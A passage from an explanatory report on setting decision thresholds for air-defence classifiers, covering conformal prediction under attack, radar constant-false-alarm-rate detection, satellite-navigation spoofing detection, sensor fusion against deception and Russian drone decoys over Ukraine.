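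About 90 per cent of the answers will then include the true class, whatever the classifier's faults, as long as the new objects come from the same source as the examples. This share, called coverage, is an average over all objects, so it can hide the errors that matter most. If 5 per cent of objects are threats, a system that always answered "decoy" would have 95 per cent coverage and miss every threat. An air-defence version would need a separate cut-off for each class.

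An attack breaks the coverage guarantee because the new objects no longer resemble the examples. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) shows that ordinary prediction sets fall below the guaranteed coverage under attack, while robust sets maintain it. Robust methods include every class that might have qualified before an alteration of a given size, so their sets are larger and less useful.

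Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, reduce this penalty by using networks whose output can change only a little when the input changes a little. They also found a subtle mathematical mistake in an earlier guarantee, and a later paper had repeated the mistake.

Another approach is to choose the cut-off using manipulated examples. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that this can keep coverage between 87 and 93 per cent, for a target of 90, over a range of attack strengths. Using more strongly manipulated examples shifts this range of strengths upwards but doesn't widen it, so the defender still has to guess roughly how strong the attack will be.

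An attacker may ignore coverage and instead make the prediction sets as large as possible, as in the attacks that *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes. If the classifier returns "threat or decoy" for every object, the coverage guarantee still holds, but the crew has to decide every case, perhaps in six seconds.

The same problem affects systems that can decline to answer, as Ralston's often did under a 1 per cent error limit. *Learning to Verify* (2026) says that researchers should judge such systems by both the quality of their answers and the share of inputs they decide. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) proves that the option to abstain, used optimally, never leaves the decision-maker worse off, even when the people or objects being classified manipulate their features. To use it optimally, an air-defence designer would have to know how much harm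 delay would cause and predict the enemy's response.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

When a defence stops an attack whose designer didn't know about the defence, the test shows only that this attack fails. An enemy who studies the defence can try a different attack.

Kalita and Singh demonstrate this with a consistency check. Their system makes six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and measures whether the label and confidence stay the same. They wanted to know when this check adds information beyond the classifier's own confidence. They scored each method by the area under its operating curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

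On clean images, the check was worse than confidence at picking out wrong labels (0.82 against 0.88 for one group of networks) and took 8 to 15 times as much computing. A mild change flips a label only when the top two classes are close, and the confidence already shows how close they are.

Manipulated images gave the opposite result. The consistency check scored 0.83 at telling them from clean images, while the classifier's confidence scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack had made the classifier very confident in wrong answers. Kalita and Singh recommend consistency checks only where there is reason to think that the confidence is corrupted. The check also helped with noisy images, but only when there were labelled examples of similar noise to train on.

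They then gave the attacker knowledge of the check and varied how hard it tried to avoid detection. The table shows the results for four networks.

| Attacker | Attacks that changed the label | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the check | 98% | 0.81 |
| Tries moderately to avoid it | 70% | 0.67 |
| Tries hard to avoid it | 6% | 0.09 |

The first row alone would make the check look like a good defence. The middle row should worry a defender most, since seven attacks in ten still succeed and the check is much less able to spot them. In the last row, an attacker who tries hard avoids detection but almost none of its attacks work, though an enemy who sends hundreds of drones might accept even that. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks of this kind, and they do not claim that the check makes a classifier robust.

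The same caution applies to Qian and Xing's coverage figures, which come from a simple one-step attack. Anyone testing an air-defence classifier should give a separate team full knowledge of the defence, let it attack the system, and report the team's best result. Even that result would be only a lower bound on the harm an enemy could do, because the enemy may think of an attack the team did not.

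## Radar and satellite-navigation experiments

Radar engineers had to set thresholds in changing conditions long before anyone trained a neural network. Waves, rain and hills send back echoes, as targets do, and engineers call these unwanted echoes clutter. A threshold that suits a calm sea can produce many false alarms in a storm.

### A threshold that follows the background

A radar divides its view into small cells and measures the power of the echo in each. In plain noise, the chance that an empty cell exceeds λ times the average noise power is e^(−λ). For a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the threshold has to be 13.8 times the average. If the noise doubles and the threshold stays the same, the threshold is 6.9 times the new average, and the false-alarm rate rises to one in a thousand. A radar that examines a million cells per scan would go from an average of one false alarm per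 scan to a thousand.

The standard remedy is constant-false-alarm-rate detection. For each cell it tests, the radar

1. takes a block of cells on either side,
2. skips the ones right next to the tested cell, because a target's echo may spill into them,
3. averages the power in the rest,
4. multiplies that average by a factor that depends on the chosen false-alarm rate, and
5. reports a detection if the tested cell exceeds the result.

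The radar applies the Neyman-Pearson rule to each cell, setting the threshold by multiplying the average noise in neighbouring cells by a fixed factor. When the noise doubles, so do the average and the threshold, and the false-alarm rate stays the same. Because the average is only an estimate, the factor has to include a margin. With 16 neighbouring cells and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the margin raises the factor from 13.8 to about 22, which makes the radar miss some weak targets.

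Constant-false-alarm-rate detection guarantees its false-alarm rate only for empty cells. A decoy or an airliner sends back a real echo and should cross the threshold. The method therefore limits how much noise reaches the classifier, but can't help the classifier tell a threat from a decoy.

Cell-averaging detection relies on the neighbouring cells resembling the tested one. A second aircraft in a neighbouring cell raises the average and can hide the aircraft in the tested cell. At a coastline, some neighbouring cells cover land and others water. Some versions therefore average the cells on each side separately and use the higher or lower average.

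More elaborate detectors can hold their intended false-alarm rate under some conditions. *Adaptive Radar Detection in joint Range and Azimuth* (2025) set a threshold for one strength of simulated clutter, then varied the strength and the correlation between successive echoes. The false-alarm rate stayed practically at the intended one in a thousand.

Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, explain that real sea clutter is spiky and varies with distance and time, so classical detectors can lose control of their false-alarm rate. They trained a network only on echoes without targets, which it learned to reconstruct, so an echo that it reconstructs badly may contain a target. They then used target-free data to choose the threshold that gives the desired false-alarm rate. On both simulated and recorded sea clutter, the network found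 more targets than classical detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

### Why a learned detector loses the guarantee

*CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a small example in which a radar takes several measurements of one cell. Each measurement is the strength of a possible target plus noise of unknown strength. The classical test squares the sum of the measurements and divides it by the sum of their squares. If the noise in an empty cell doubles in amplitude, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow fourfold and the ratio doesn't change, so one threshold works at every noise level.

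A learned detector is trained to minimize its average error over examples with many noise levels. This training does not require the false-alarm rate to be the same at each level. Diskin and colleagues prove that, with many measurements and a weak target, the score of the best such detector equals the classical score plus a term that depends on the noise. In their example, that term grows with the noise, so a threshold that gives one false alarm in a thousand at low noise gives more at high noise.

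The operating curve doesn't show this because, at any single noise level, the extra term is about the same for every cell and so doesn't change their ranking. The learned detector's curve therefore looks as good as the classical detector's. Each point on the curve assumes that somebody has found the right threshold for the conditions.

*Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022) describes a training method that generates many target-free examples at each noise level and penalises the network if its scores are distributed differently from one level to another. In simulations where the noise did not follow a bell curve, the learned detectors clearly beat the classical test, and the penalised network also kept its false-alarm rate nearly constant. However, the penalty can only compare conditions that the designers thought to simulate.

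The performance of learned detectors depends heavily on their training examples. In *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), which used computer-generated echoes, a network trained on a basic set did worse than the classical method. With empty and more varied examples added, it did much better than the classical method, and its false-alarm rate on the test data stayed below the target of one in a thousand. It still performed poorly on faint, distorted echoes. *Radar Detection through Rectified Flow Matching* (2026) also reports a learned detector that outperforms conventional ones, but warns that a basic assumption about how targets change the signal may fail in very uneven clutter.

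The labels can also be wrong. People can't recognise a ship in raw radar data as they would in a photograph, so experts have to do the labelling, and even they make mistakes when clutter hides the target. In *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026), Zang, Lin and colleagues propose a training method that tolerates some wrong labels. Ordinary training can carry the mistakes into the network's probabilities. Suppose experts labelled a random tenth of real targets as clutter and never made the opposite mistake. A network that perfectly learned how often targets were labelled as targets would give even an unmistakable one a probability of 0.9, so a system with a threshold of 0.95 would never fire.

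### Estimating the error rate without labels

Once a detector is in use, nobody can quickly check which echoes were real targets, so the same team looked for a way to estimate its error rate without that check. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 hourly recordings from a coastal radar at Yantai in China, made over nearly three days in November 2022. The recordings cover smooth to rough seas (sea states 2 to 5) and show two steel buoys and passing cargo ships. The researchers added echoes from one simulated target. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each on the other 70.

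The simplest estimate of a detector's accuracy is its average confidence. A detector that is 95 per cent sure on average should be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, but only if it is calibrated for the sea it is now observing. When the clutter changes, the detector can give wrong answers with high confidence, so its average confidence is no longer a reliable estimate of its accuracy.

Zang and colleagues instead compare the detector's output with the mix of classes in the training data. Suppose 20 per cent of the training cells contained targets. On a new day, the detector labels 50 of 100 cells as targets and 50 as clutter, always with a confidence of 0.95. Average confidence suggests an error rate of 5 per cent. The new method assigns 20 "target" and 80 "clutter" labels to the 100 outputs, in line with the training mix, so that the average gap between each label and the detector's probability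 is as small as possible. Seventy outputs get the same label the detector gave them, with a gap of 0.05 each, and the other 30 get the opposite label, with a gap of 0.95 each. The average gap is 0.32, so the estimated error rate is 32 per cent. If only 20 cells really contain targets, the detector must be wrong about at least 30.

A variant counts the outputs whose cost exceeds a cut-off. The researchers choose the cut-off so that the method gives the right error rate on labelled data from training. In this example, the variant would give 30 per cent. Counting outputs instead of averaging their costs keeps a few extreme values from distorting the result.

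The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true error rates. The average gives equal weight to each band of true error rates, so the many easy recordings don't hide the few bad ones.

| Task | Average confidence | New method | Variant with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target or clutter | 32.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Clutter or one of four target types | 38.3 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

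Average confidence did worst when the detector was making the most errors, which is when operators most need a warning.

The new method assumes that the mix of classes has not changed since training, which is reasonable for a coastal radar watching buoys and passing ships, but in an air raid the attacker sets the mix. If 50 of the 100 cells in the example contained targets, the detector could be right nearly every time and the method would still give an error rate of 32 per cent. The counting method for label shift makes the opposite assumption, that only the mix has changed, so a defence that ran both could get two different explanations for the same data.

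The estimate also counts every error equally. A rise in the error rate from 5 to 15 per cent could mean more wasted shots or more missed threats, and the threshold should move in opposite directions in the two cases.

### Aircraft that the system has never seen

A recogniser can also receive signals from a type of aircraft that was not in its training data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JointHRRP-Net* with range profiles, which show how strongly each part of an aircraft along the line of sight reflects the radar. Their network separates the aircraft's signal from the jamming, then identifies both.

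On simulated profiles of 12 aircraft types, the network identified the right type 94 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the best existing method. When noise and jamming were both at their strongest, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent. On measured profiles of three aircraft types, the network scored 96 per cent and the best existing method 95. The jamming was synthetic in every test, including those on measured profiles.

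For the test with unknown aircraft, they trained the network on nine of the simulated types and held back three. The system rejects an aircraft as unknown when its score passes a threshold they set at 0.5. It accepted 99.75 per cent of the known aircraft and had an accuracy of 96.29 per cent on them. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 90.53 per cent, so it rates a random unknown aircraft as less familiar than a random known one about 91 times in 100.

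The AUROC does not say how many unknown aircraft the system rejects at any particular threshold, and Zhao and colleagues do not report the share for theirs. A rough idea comes from assuming that the scores of known and unknown aircraft form bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 90.53 per cent then corresponds to curves about 1.9 standard deviations apart, with these results:

| Known aircraft accepted | Unknown aircraft rejected |
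|---|---|
| 99.75% | 17% |
| 95% | 58% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 58% | 95% |

The real scores may be distributed differently, so the true shares could be much better or worse. But the table shows how a system can accept nearly all known aircraft, have an AUROC above 90 per cent and still misidentify most unknown aircraft as known types.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft arrive and 100 are of unknown types. The most lenient threshold in the table would misname 83 of the unknown aircraft and leave two known ones unidentified. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known aircraft would misname 42 unknown ones and leave 45 known ones unidentified. If the network knows only military types, each misnamed aircraft could be a civilian one labelled as military. That is a far worse error than leaving a known aircraft unidentified while there is time for another look, so a threshold of 0.5 would be hard to justify.

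### Recognising false radar targets

An opponent can also make a radar report objects that do not exist. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) sorts the defences into three groups. Prevention makes the radar's own signal harder to imitate, mitigation reduces the effect of the false signals, and detection alerts the system that a target may be false and sometimes identifies the kind of deception.

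The equipment that produces a false target can leave small irregularities in the signal, which help distinguish it from a real target. Comparing measurements from several radars in different places can also expose a false target, because making the same object appear in the same position to all of them is harder than faking a single echo.

A constant false-alarm rate does not protect against false targets, which must cross the detection threshold to be effective. The classifier therefore needs a separate class for false targets, with its own base rate and misclassification penalties. Calatrava and colleagues note that studies in this field are hard to compare systematically because their assumptions and goals differ so much.

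### A written cost table

*GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (Wesson, Gross and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector for satellite-navigation receivers that sets explicit penalties for wrong decisions. It classifies each signal as clean, reflected off buildings, spoofed or jammed, based on the total power received and the distortion of the signal. Neither measurement is reliable alone. For example, a detector that used only power would raise the alarm whenever someone drove past with a small illegal jammer.

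They gave the worst mistake a cost of 1 and scaled the others to it.

| Receiver's decision | Really clean | Really reflected | Really spoofed | Really jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reflected | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Spoofed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Jammed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Undetected spoofing has the largest penalty because the receiver may report a dangerously wrong position. Undetected jamming has a slightly smaller penalty because a jammer has less control over what the receiver reports. A false alarm has a penalty of 0.4 because the receiver stops reporting a good position. Confusing spoofing with jamming has a penalty of only 0.2 because the receiver stops reporting a position either way.

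Under the least-cost rule, if a signal can only be clean or spoofed, the receiver should raise the alarm when the probability of spoofing is above 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or about 0.29. Now suppose a signal has a 60 per cent chance of being clean, a 20 per cent chance of being spoofed and a 20 per cent chance of being jammed. Calling it clean has an expected cost of 0.38, and calling it either spoofed or jammed has an expected cost of 0.28. The receiver should therefore raise the alarm even though the signal is probably clean.

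The detector also needs a base rate for each signal condition. Wesson and colleagues started with the rates from a drive through a city, slightly raised those for reflections and jamming, and assumed a small chance of spoofing to represent a heightened threat. The resulting rates were 60 per cent clean, 20 per cent reflected, 5 per cent spoofed and 15 per cent jammed.

They then simulated two million pairs of power and distortion measurements, divided the plane of possible pairs into small cells, and initially assigned each cell the class most common in it. The computer went along the borders between classes and switched a cell to the neighbouring class whenever that lowered the average penalty. For the final borders, the penalties for some errors also depended on severity, so errors involving weak reflections or weak jamming were penalised less than those involving strong ones.

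The penalties assigned to different errors affected the detector's decision boundaries. In the simulation, it classified 88 per cent of reflected signals as clean, because most reflections do little harm and looking for them more aggressively would cause more false alarms. It missed about 9 per cent of spoofed signals and 2 per cent of jammed ones.

They also tested the detector on 27 recordings of satellite signals. Three were clean, 14 came from cities with many reflections, six contained spoofing attacks made in a laboratory, and four combined a real jammer's output with clean signals. The detector raised no false alarms on clean signals. It flagged every measurement during the jamming and during five of the spoofing attacks, but in those five it labelled the spoofing as jamming 82 per cent of the time. In the sixth, an especially subtle attack that would be hard to carry out outside a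 laboratory, it flagged 76 per cent of the measurements.

On signals with reflections, the false-alarm rate was 0.57 per cent. The receiver makes ten decisions per second on each satellite, so one satellite would cause a false alarm about every 18 seconds. Wesson and colleagues calculate that requiring simultaneous alarms on six satellites would reduce this to about one false alarm in 2.5 years. This assumes that reflections affect each satellite's signal independently, but a tall building could easily disturb several at once. Wesson and colleagues also removed brief bursts of unintentional jamming from the city recordings, so a receiver on a real street would sound the alarm more often, though these extra alarms would be correct.

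The results give the share of each kind of error but not the total cost. Multiplying those shares by the cost table and the assumed base rates, and leaving out the subtle attack, gives the detector an average cost of about 0.04 per decision, compared with 0.225 for a receiver that always assumed the signal was clean. With the same weights, the detector's accuracy is only about 78 per cent, because it calls most reflected signals clean and most spoofed ones jammed, so it would look mediocre if judged on accuracy alone.

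The method also applies to air defence, but with different numbers. A receiver that detects a possible attack can stop giving a position, which causes moderate disruption. A crew that suspects its radar picture is false has no equally safe option, because holding fire is a miss if the aircraft is hostile.

Wesson and colleagues published their code, including decision rules for three sets of error costs, so that others can substitute their own costs. Nine years later, the newest radar studies above still don't weight errors by cost.

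### What radar studies measure

The table below shows which data in the main experiments came from real sensors and how the researchers judged the results.

| Study | Measured data | Simulated data | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Radar Detection in joint Range and Azimuth* | None | All | False-alarm rate and correct classification |
| *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* | None | All | Operating curve and false-alarm rate |
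| *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* | None | All | Targets found at a set false-alarm rate |
| Rouzoumka and colleagues | Sea clutter and small targets | Further clutter and targets | Targets found at a set false-alarm rate |
| Zang and colleagues | Sea clutter, buoys and ships | One target type | Gap between estimated and true error rate |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three aircraft types | 12 aircraft types and all jamming | Accuracy and AUROC |
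| Wesson and colleagues | Satellite signals, with staged attacks | Data used to set the borders | Share of each kind of error |

Maximizing detections at a fixed false-alarm rate is a sensible goal for a detector, which only has to distinguish targets from empty cells. It isn't enough for a classifier that must distinguish threats from decoys or friends, because its threshold depends on the probability of a threat and how harmful each kind of error would be.

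The two studies closest to that task, by Zang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, report neither their classifiers' calibration nor a cost-weighted error. *RadProPoser* (2025) does report an expected calibration error for radar and corrects its probabilities to reduce it, but the system estimates people's body positions. These are only a few papers from a large literature, and other groups may have measured the calibration of aircraft classifiers. The published figures for JointHRRP-Net don't show how often it is right when it assigns a probability of 90 per cent, which a crew with a threshold of 0.9 would need to know.

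## Experiments on combining sensors

A single sensor is seldom reliable enough to base a decision on, so air-defence systems combine several, a practice called sensor fusion. Fusion can turn weak evidence into strong evidence if the sensors' errors are independent, but a deceptive opponent tries to cause errors in several sensors at once.

### Why several mediocre sensors can be enough

Suppose a sensor reads "hostile" for 80 per cent of hostile aircraft and 20 per cent of friendly ones, which gives that reading a likelihood ratio of 4. If 90 per cent of the aircraft are friendly, one such reading raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile from 10 to 31 per cent. When sensors err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so "hostile" readings from three such sensors have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the probability to 88 per cent. Readings from five raise it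 to 99 per cent.

Ralston adds three sources to his four hypothetical sensors, and these are weak too. One, for example, checks whether aircraft keep to the permitted routes, and it gives a "hostile" reading for half the hostiles but also for a fifth of the friends. Yet adding all three cuts the share of friends declared hostile from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, with half of all hostiles still declared hostile.

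Ralston assumes that his sensors err independently. A ground observer's eyesight has nothing to do with whether an aircraft's transponder works. But he considers the assumption doubtful for the track network, which gathers identifications from many sources that may include the same observer's sighting. He leaves partial correlation to later research.

Assuming that the sources are independent can change whether a crew fires. In Ralston's main case, the rule requires a ratio of 81, and his original four sources together give at most 270. If the network's "hostile" label merely repeated the observer's, its factor of 4 would have to be removed, leaving a ratio of at most 67.5, which is too low to justify firing.

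### When one trick fools two sensors

Two sensors that each err 5 per cent of the time will both err at once 0.25 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. If an opponent can fool both at once one time in ten, that rate rises to about 10 per cent, or 40 times as high.

Suppose that 10 per cent of arriving objects are threats and the rest are decoys. When both sensors read "threat", software that multiplies their likelihood ratios gets 19 × 19 = 361, and so a 98 per cent probability that the object is a threat. If one decoy in ten fools both sensors, the true probability is about 50 per cent. A crew with a threshold of 0.9 would fire at all these objects, and about half of its shots would go to decoys. The software is badly overconfident only when the sensors agree, which is when the crew fires.

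Adding sensors doesn't help if the same trick fools them all. When one decoy in ten produces a "threat" reading on every sensor, the likelihood ratio of unanimous "threat" readings cannot exceed 10, however many sensors there are. A third sensor that the trick doesn't affect, with the same 5 per cent error rate, would raise the true probability that the target is a threat from 50 to 95 per cent.

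The same limit applies to friendly aircraft. If something makes every source mistake the same friends for enemies, and this happens to more than about 1.2 per cent of friends, firing is not justified under a rule that requires a ratio of 81, however many sources agree.

### Attacks on one sensor at a time

Most published experiments on deceiving fused sensors concern road vehicles. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most complete test of camera and radar together in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They ran two programs that detect objects and three that estimate distances on public driving recordings, corrupting the data from one sensor at a time. The table shows each program's worst result relative to its result on clean data.

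| Program | Measure | Worst camera attack | Worst radar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | Down 26% | Down 4% |
| CRN | Detection score | Down 25% | Down 8% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | 3.4 times as large | 1.2 times as large |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | 5.3 times as large | 1.1 times as large |
| DORN | Distance error | 4.5 times as large | 1.2 times as large |

Moderate camera attacks often did nearly as much harm as the strongest ones.

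These results do not show that radar is hard to fool, because CRN relied little on the radar in the first place. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points lowered its detection score by less than 3 per cent. Zhou and colleagues explain that a camera image is dense and a car's radar returns are sparse. The detectors typically find objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match, which discards many false points along with some true ones. The attacks also aimed only to lower general performance, and an opponent who wanted to create one particular false object might do better.

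*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of physical attacks on sensors, describes the problem of a dominant sensor, whose reading largely determines the fused result. In one case, false readings from a single sensor corrupted an instrument that calculates its tilt from three different sensors. In another, a self-driving system fixed its position with satellite navigation, motion sensors and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. When the lidar and motion sensor readings were both uncertain, the satellite signal dominated, and an attacker could take over the result by spoofing it.

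This can happen even when the software weights its sensors sensibly. A standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the square of its typical error. If satellite navigation is typically wrong by 1 metre and the other sensors together by 0.1 metres, the satellite position gets about 1 per cent of the weight, and a false shift of 10 metres moves the combined position by 10 centimetres. If the other sensors' error grows to 3 metres, the satellite position gets 90 per cent of the weight, and the same false shift moves the combined position by 9 metres. The weights reflect how precise each sensor normally is, and a false signal can look just as precise as a true one.

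Earlier experiments with neural networks also found that clean inputs don't necessarily make up for a corrupted one. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (2020), Yu, Lee and colleagues fooled a network that combined colour and heat images by attacking only one of the two. According to *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022), when one of a network's three inputs is attacked, it does not necessarily do better than a network with a single input.

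Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), however, conclude in *SoK*, a separate review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, that fusion makes single-sensor attacks much harder, since a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has hidden from the lidar. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in their survey, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines sensors. Most of the published success rates are therefore little guide to how the attacks would perform against fused systems, and the protection from fusion is also largely unmeasured.

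Even fewer studies cover coordinated attacks. In a simulation in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026), coordinated false inputs fooled a fused detector in 85.5 per cent of 400 scenes.

### Confidence when one input is wrong

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* that a fused classifier's confidence can rise when one of its inputs degrades, although it should fall. This happened because the classifiers tended to base their confidence on only some of the inputs. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested AI models that handle text, images and sound. Corrupting all three raised the expected calibration error from 5.8 to 10.5 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers that the models gave with high confidence from 17 to 32 per cent.

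Ma and colleagues propose training classifiers on the principle that confidence should not increase when an input is removed. This holds on average, because more evidence usually makes a decision clearer, but it can be wrong for an individual object. Suppose two sensors each give a "hostile" reading with a likelihood ratio of 4, and a third gives a "friend" reading with a ratio of 1/4. The combined ratio is 4. Removing the third reading raises it to 16, so the correct probability that the aircraft is hostile also rises. A classifier that followed the principle strictly would misstate the probability in cases like this, where sensors disagree and a crew most needs it to be right.

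### Falling back to fewer sensors

A fused detector can fail completely when it loses one sensor, even if the others still work. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested detectors that combine cameras with lidar. It scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. Without lidar, three ordinary fused detectors scored zero, while a camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same scenes.

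Their remedy, Grace-BEV, adds a separate route through the network that uses only the cameras. Engineers train this route first, and a small program then sets its weight. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, MoME, which sends each possible object to a camera decoder, a lidar decoder or one that uses both. The table gives the scores from the two studies.

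| Detector | All sensors working | Lidar lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT, an ordinary fused detector | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| The same, trained with sensors randomly switched off | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| The same, with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| CMT, the detector MoME builds on | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

A fallback route can therefore leave performance in clean conditions unchanged. Grace-BEV added 0.05 milliseconds to each decision, and MoME added 4, for a total of about 270. Switching sensors off during training lowered BEVFusion-MIT's score by 10.8 points when all its sensors were working, but CMT also trains this way and still scores 70.3, so the loss depends on the design of the network.

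Other designs keep working when a sensor fails. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector that keeps 85 per cent of its score without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes one that turns to the cameras when the lidar fails.

Park and colleagues also tried running all three decoders and taking the most confident answer. With all sensors working, the score fell from 70.3 to 33.4. They had trained the decoders separately, so a confidence of 0.9 from one did not mean the same as 0.9 from another. An air-defence system that relied on its most confident sensor to identify targets would run the same risk.

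These tests cover sensor failure, which is easier to handle than deception. A network can learn to recognise a dead lidar because it returns no points, but a spoofed sensor can keep sending normal-looking data. Even with no lidar data, Grace-BEV gave its lidar-guided route about half the weight, down from 81 per cent in clean conditions. Zhang and colleagues say that this weight is not a calibrated estimate of the sensor's reliability, so it should not be used as one when setting a threshold. A fallback also helps little when one cause degrades all the sensors. In the heaviest simulated snow, which affected both cameras and lidar, BEVFusion-MIT scored 0.5 and Grace-BEV raised that only to 2.5.

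### Requiring sensors to agree

A simpler defence is to have the sensors vote. The table covers three sensors that each misclassify 5 per cent of threats and 5 per cent of harmless objects, with independent errors. In the last two columns, an opponent controls one sensor and uses it either to hide threats or to make harmless objects look like threats.

| Fire when | Misses, no attack | False alarms, no attack | Misses, one sensor hiding threats | False alarms, one sensor faking threats |
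|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reads "threat" | 0.01% | 14% | 0.25% | 100% |
| Two of the three do | 0.7% | 0.7% | 10% | 10% |
| All three do | 14% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.25% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree protects very well against firing at friends, but it misses one threat in seven under ordinary conditions, and an opponent can hide every threat by fooling one sensor. Requiring two out of three is the only one of these rules that still works when the opponent controls any one sensor, though it fails completely if the opponent controls two. Because firing at a friendly aircraft is much worse than wasting a shot, a defender could reasonably require all three sensors to agree before deciding that an aircraft is not friendly, but only two before deciding that an enemy drone is armed.

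Voting compares only the sensors' final labels, but Zhou and colleagues propose comparing their measurements as well. To compare distance estimates, they divide the difference between the two sensors' estimates by the sum of their uncertainties. If radar puts an object at 8.0 ± 0.1 km and a camera puts it at 9.5 ± 0.4 km, the result is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, a sign that something is wrong.

The number does not show which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the scene from the previous few moments and distrusting the sensor that differs more from the prediction. They have not built or tested this, and they leave the question of how much it would reduce performance in clean conditions to future work.

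Checks over time have a sound basis. The review of attacks on autonomous vehicles notes that many attacks can't sustain a precise error from one frame to the next, so the false object flickers or moves implausibly. It also notes that an attacker who can sustain the error is harder to catch, and that consistency checks work best where the surroundings offer many features to compare, which an empty sky does not.

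In air defence, these checks would also flag sensors that nobody is attacking. If one sensor's data arrive half a second late, a jet-powered drone flying at 600 kilometres an hour appears 83 metres from its true position. Two sensors with a combined uncertainty of 25 metres would then disagree by more than three times that uncertainty.

### From cars to air defence

The same calculations of joint error apply to any combination of sensors, and relying too heavily on one sensor is dangerous in any system. The finding that cameras dominate probably does not carry over to air defence, where systems usually rely on radar to find and track distant aircraft. A false radar signal may therefore do far more harm there than it did in the car experiments. The scores in those experiments also count missed objects and false detections without distinguishing friend from enemy. No car sensor resembles identification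 friend or foe (IFF), which needs the target's cooperation and has failed in war.

Decoys are a bigger problem for these checks, which all look for sensors that contradict one another or an earlier observation. Spoofing may cause such contradictions, but a decoy passes every check because radar, cameras and microphones will all correctly report something flying at the same place and speed. A second sensor adds much against decoys only if it detects a physical difference between decoys and real threats that the first one does not.

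Designers can allow for common errors by including a guess at the joint error rate in the fusion formula. In the example with two sensors, assuming that 1 per cent of decoys fool both at once lowers the ratio for two "threat" readings from 361 to 72, and the probability from 98 to 89 per cent. That probability is still far too high if one decoy in ten actually fools both sensors. But it is just below a threshold of 0.9, so the crew would wait for a third sensor that the same decoy is unlikely to fool, and some real threats would get through in the meantime.

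## Decoys in the air war over Ukraine

Russia's drone campaign against Ukraine is the largest publicly documented case of an attacker changing the mix of threats and decoys from night to night. Most of the armed drones have been Shaheds, Iranian-designed propeller aircraft that Russia builds under the name Geran. Russia sends them alongside cheap decoys, mainly the Gerbera and the Parodiya, which look and fly like Shaheds on radar, according to UNITED24 Media's *From Russia with Metal Wings*.

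### How many of the drones are decoys

Ukraine's Air Force publishes a count after each night's attack. For the night of 26 October 2025 it reported 101 drones, "about 60" of them Shaheds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia strikes Ukraine with 101 drones, air defenses take out most*. The fullest analysis of these counts for 2025 is Anokhin's (2026) *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security. Anokhin notes that official sources have published the split between armed drones and decoys only since 8 September 2025.

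The share of decoys before that date is a guess. Anokhin's table estimates the number of armed drones for January to August 2025, but each estimate is 59 per cent of that month's launches, so the table can't show whether the share was rising or falling. There is no official split for 2024, and even the total is uncertain. According to Unmanned Airspace, the *Ukraine Air War Monitor*, a newsletter by the data analyst Marcus Welsch, counted 13,300 drones that year. Figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in Black Country Radio's *Russian suicide drone launches quadruple this year*, imply about 10,900.

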